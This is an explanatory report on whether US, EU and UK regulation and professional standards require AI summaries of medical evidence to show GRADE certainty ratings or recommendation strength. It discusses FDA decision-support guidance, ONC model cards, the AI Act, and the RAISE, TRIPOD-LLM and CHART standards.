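No law or regulator in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom appears to require an AI summary to show a GRADE certainty rating or the strength of a recommendation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest in its guidance on decision support, where it asks developers to describe the quality of the studies behind a recommendation. But the guidance isn't binding, and a developer could follow most of it and still leave "low certainty" out of a summary.

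### The American test for decision support

Software that supports diagnosis or treatment can count as a medical device in the United States, and some devices need FDA's clearance or approval before sale. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act exempted certain decision support for health professionals. FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it last revised on 29 January 2026. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

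1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records, clinical studies or guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

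An LLM that summarises reviews and guidelines for doctors should easily meet the conditions on images and medical information, so its exemption depends mostly on the condition on independent review. Congress also allowed the health secretary, after notice and a period for comment, to remove the exemption from a software function that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

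FDA does not treat software as "supporting" a professional if it gives a specific directive about treatment, though the agency tolerates a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. A conditional recommendation, like the one for the invented stroke drug, implies that more than one option is reasonable, so a tool designed to turn such recommendations into "prescribe the drug" could lose its exemption.

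### What the clinician should be able to see

So that users can independently review the software's recommendations, FDA recommends that developers identify the intended patients and the input information. It also recommends that they describe, in plain language, the general approach behind the recommendations (such as a meta-analysis or an expert panel) and the results of any validation studies.

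In the guidance, FDA wants recommendations to rest on "inputs that do not omit material information", and it wants a description of "the quality and robustness of the datasets or clinical studies". The low certainty of the evidence on strokes is surely material to a decision about the invented drug. But the phrase about inputs covers what goes into the software, so an LLM could read the whole guideline, including the certainty rating, and still drop the rating from its summary.

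The second phrase is more useful, but FDA's own examples suggest that a developer can satisfy it without showing a rating.

| Software in FDA's example | What the clinician receives | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Lists treatment options for kidney failure, based on guidelines | The identity of the guidelines, which describe their own development and underlying studies, and how the patient matches their criteria | Yes |
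| Ranks cancer drugs, based on a database of clinical studies | The full study reports, a brief summary of each study's strength, the basis of the ranking, and warnings from the drugs' labels | Yes |
| Ranks depression treatments, based on a database of clinical studies | No full study reports, and no indication of which studies best match the patient | No |

The cancer example has the strongest wording. FDA illustrates a study's "strength" with the number of patients, the outcome measures, randomisation and the comparison group. These details would help a doctor, but they describe individual studies, whereas GRADE rates a whole body of evidence. A doctor could read them for every trial of the invented drug and still not learn that reviewers had rated the evidence low, partly because of dropouts.

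In the kidney example, the tool can leave the information about the evidence in the guideline. A tool might fit this example if it identified the guideline and displayed "the guideline recommends the drug", even though the panel had only suggested the drug. None of the three examples mentions GRADE, confidence intervals or the strength of a panel's recommendation.

FDA has also relaxed what it asks for. Its 2022 guidance called for a detailed description of the software's logic, while the 2026 version accepts a description of the general approach (Medmarc, *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*). *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that FDA made the change without seeking public comment. FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation". The change probably matters little for missing ratings, because an account of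 how an LLM works would not tell a doctor what a particular summary had left out.

### Whether a link to the source is enough

A developer can argue that a citation with a working link satisfies the law, because the statute concerns what the software is intended to enable, and the link enables a doctor to read the full review. On this view, a doctor who doesn't click has made a professional choice. The argument has some merit, since a tool whose legal status depended on its users' habits could be exempt in one hospital and regulated as a medical device in another.

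The opposing argument is that a review isn't a safeguard if nobody has time to carry it out. FDA accepts this for urgent decisions. It says software for critical, time-sensitive tasks doesn't meet the independent-review condition because the professional is unlikely to have enough time, and it also cites automation bias as a concern. The same reasoning could apply to a doctor with two minutes between patients, but in its examples FDA assumes that the professional will have "sufficient time and training" to understand the sources. FDA adds that some developers may need to run usability tests, but it doesn't specify how many users must open a source, or how many of those must notice a problem.

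There seem to be no published figures on how often doctors open the sources behind AI evidence summaries. The physicians who used CORA, the dermatology tool, saw the cited passages without having to click, but still accepted most of its wrong answers when a passage seemed to support them.

A link is also a weak safeguard against omissions, because an omission gives a doctor no particular reason to click. It is safer to put the rating in the summary and link to the reasons for it. A rating such as "low certainty" takes only two words, so it should add little to the information overload that FDA warns developers to avoid. FDA also advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first.

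### Testing the tool that doctors use

The FDA might eventually ask for direct tests of how generative AI handles uncertainty. It outlined possible tests in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it opened for comment on 18 August 2026. The paper is not draft guidance and does not propose any policy change.

FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices may not cover AI tools that summarise evidence. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA did not say which generative AI functions count as devices. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked FDA to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device from the framework.

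FDA is considering a risk grid for software that is a medical device, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). One axis is how independently the software acts, ranging from giving information that doesn't direct the user, to giving information that does, to acting under supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. FDA would expect more evidence as the risk rises.

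A faithful summary of the evidence on the invented drug would probably count as non-directive, while "clinicians should offer the drug" would be directive. FDA would judge the output by its substance, so adding a line that tells the user to consult a doctor would not make directive advice less directive. The law firm WSGR reports that the same output may carry a different risk for a generalist than for a specialist. This is relevant to tools such as OpenEvidence, whose users often ask about fields other than their own.

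The FDA would evaluate "the final user-facing device", as configured for real use, rather than the underlying model alone. This is the right approach for evidence summaries because the prompt and the search method can matter as much as the LLM.

Tests would cover up to ten elements, depending on the device. The most relevant is calibration and uncertainty, which would treat false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure. If the evidence is of low certainty, an answer that "the drug reduces strokes" should fail such a test, but one that it "may reduce strokes" could pass even with no rating. Calibration usually means that a tool's confidence matches how often it is right, not that it passes on the reviewers' confidence in the evidence. A tool could correctly report, with high confidence, that a review found fewer strokes and still omit the reviewers' doubts about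 the result. Testers would therefore need to check separately whether answers include the ratings.

The FDA would want the people who score these tests to be independent of the developer, and it would expect the same of an LLM judge. Independence would not make an LLM judge good at finding omissions, and the judges that Fox and colleagues tested missed most of them.

After the benchmarks, developers would confirm the software's performance in more realistic conditions, using methods that range from running it on past cases to a prospective study. FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps developers through FDA review, strongly favours this approach because studies before release are expensive and test only one version of the software. For missing ratings, the approach would work only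 if the monitoring regularly compared summaries with their sources.

Updates raise a similar problem, since the company that supplies the LLM may change it without involving the device manufacturer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is considering controls for changes, from records in the manufacturer's quality system to authorisation before the change takes effect.

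None of this is likely to become policy quickly. FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance. Covington points out that FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and that key guidance followed only years later.

### Transparency rules for health-record software

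A separate US rule covers decision support inside electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for this software, to which it added requirements for "decision support interventions" (ONC, 2024). According to Healthcare Dive's report on the final rule, certified developers must let certain users see information such as how to use a tool, its known risks and how the developer maintains it.

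For predictive tools, including AI, the required details are called a "model card". A model card describes the software, not the evidence behind each answer, so a hospital could learn from it how the developer validated a summariser, but not that the evidence on the invented drug is of low certainty. The requirement applies only to tools that come as part of certified health-record software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). A doctor who uses a separate website may have no model card to consult.

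ONC now wants to drop the model card requirement. Its proposed rule, HTI-5, would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One revision would "fully remove" the model cards, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The agency cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*.

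In late August 2026, ONC still described HTI-5 as a proposal, so the 2024 requirements remained in force. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advises developers not to remove existing features in anticipation of the change. If ONC finalises HTI-5, doctors would see no fewer certainty ratings than before, but hospitals would lose a source of information about how developers tested their tools.

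### Device and AI law in Europe

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. EU guidance adds that the software must do more than store, transmit or simply search for data, and must serve individual patients. Software that only provides scientific literature or generic treatment pathways does not count as serving individual patients.

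A tool that summarises a Cochrane review the same way for every reader is therefore probably not a medical device, but one that uses a patient's age, heart rhythm and bleeding history to advise on the stroke drug probably is. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that prescribing software can be a device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses. Cases in between are harder to classify, such as when a doctor types "my 82-year-old patient" into a tool that its maker describes as a literature search.

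A summariser that counts as a medical device would usually need assessment by an outside body, because EU law places software that informs treatment decisions in at least the second-lowest risk class (IIa). That assessment would also make it "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". They must also be designed to help the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias. The Act does not mention ratings of evidence, but a regulator could argue that users cannot interpret "may reduce strokes" appropriately without the certainty rating.

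These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the start date for AI in medical devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as 2 August 2028. Some other duties already apply, whether or not a tool is a device. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to describe the models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build on them. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to make clear that the user is dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, but this disclosure does not show a doctor how certain a finding is.

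British device law also depends on the intended purpose. Under MHRA guidance, software that only provides reference information for a professional is generally not a medical device, but software that applies automated reasoning to guide a decision usually is. An LLM summariser is hard to classify because it composes its answer but may not add advice. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In England's NHS, the safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 may apply even if the tool is not a device, but they would cover a missing rating only if somebody identified it as a hazard.

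### Standards for reviewers and researchers

The best-known professional standard for AI in systematic reviews is RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis), a set of recommendations for reviewers, developers of their tools and other groups. Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence backed it in a joint statement in 2025. Under that statement, reviewers remain responsible for their review and must report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements. A GRADE rating is a judgement, so reviewers should disclose when software suggested one.

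RAISE also asks developers to be open about how well their tools work and where they fail. This concerns uncertainty about the tool. RAISE mainly covers how people produce a review, not how a commercial service summarises it afterwards. Cochrane can require its own authors to follow RAISE's recommendations, but not companies that sell summaries to hospitals.

Two reporting guidelines from 2025 cover research on the tools themselves. TRIPOD-LLM is a checklist of 19 main items for studies that develop or evaluate LLMs in healthcare. Under it, researchers should explain how they measured performance and discuss the statistical uncertainty of their results. For example, if 6 of a developer's 300 test summaries lack a certainty rating, the omission rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%. A good report would include that range. This would tell readers how precise the test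 result is, but the tool's summaries could still leave out how certain the medical evidence is.

CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, is more relevant because it covers studies of chatbots that summarise clinical evidence or give health advice. Its 12 reporting items include the researchers' prompts and their definition of a successful answer. Researchers could follow CHART and still count "the drug reduces strokes" as correct if their definition ignored the certainty of the evidence, but readers of their report could see that definition and discount the result.

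Both guidelines apply to researchers who publish studies, and mainly when a journal requires them. They require nothing of a company that publishes no study, and they don't limit what it can sell. A hospital could fill part of this gap by requiring in its contract that the seller provide an evaluation that follows CHART and counts a missing certainty rating or recommendation strength as an error.
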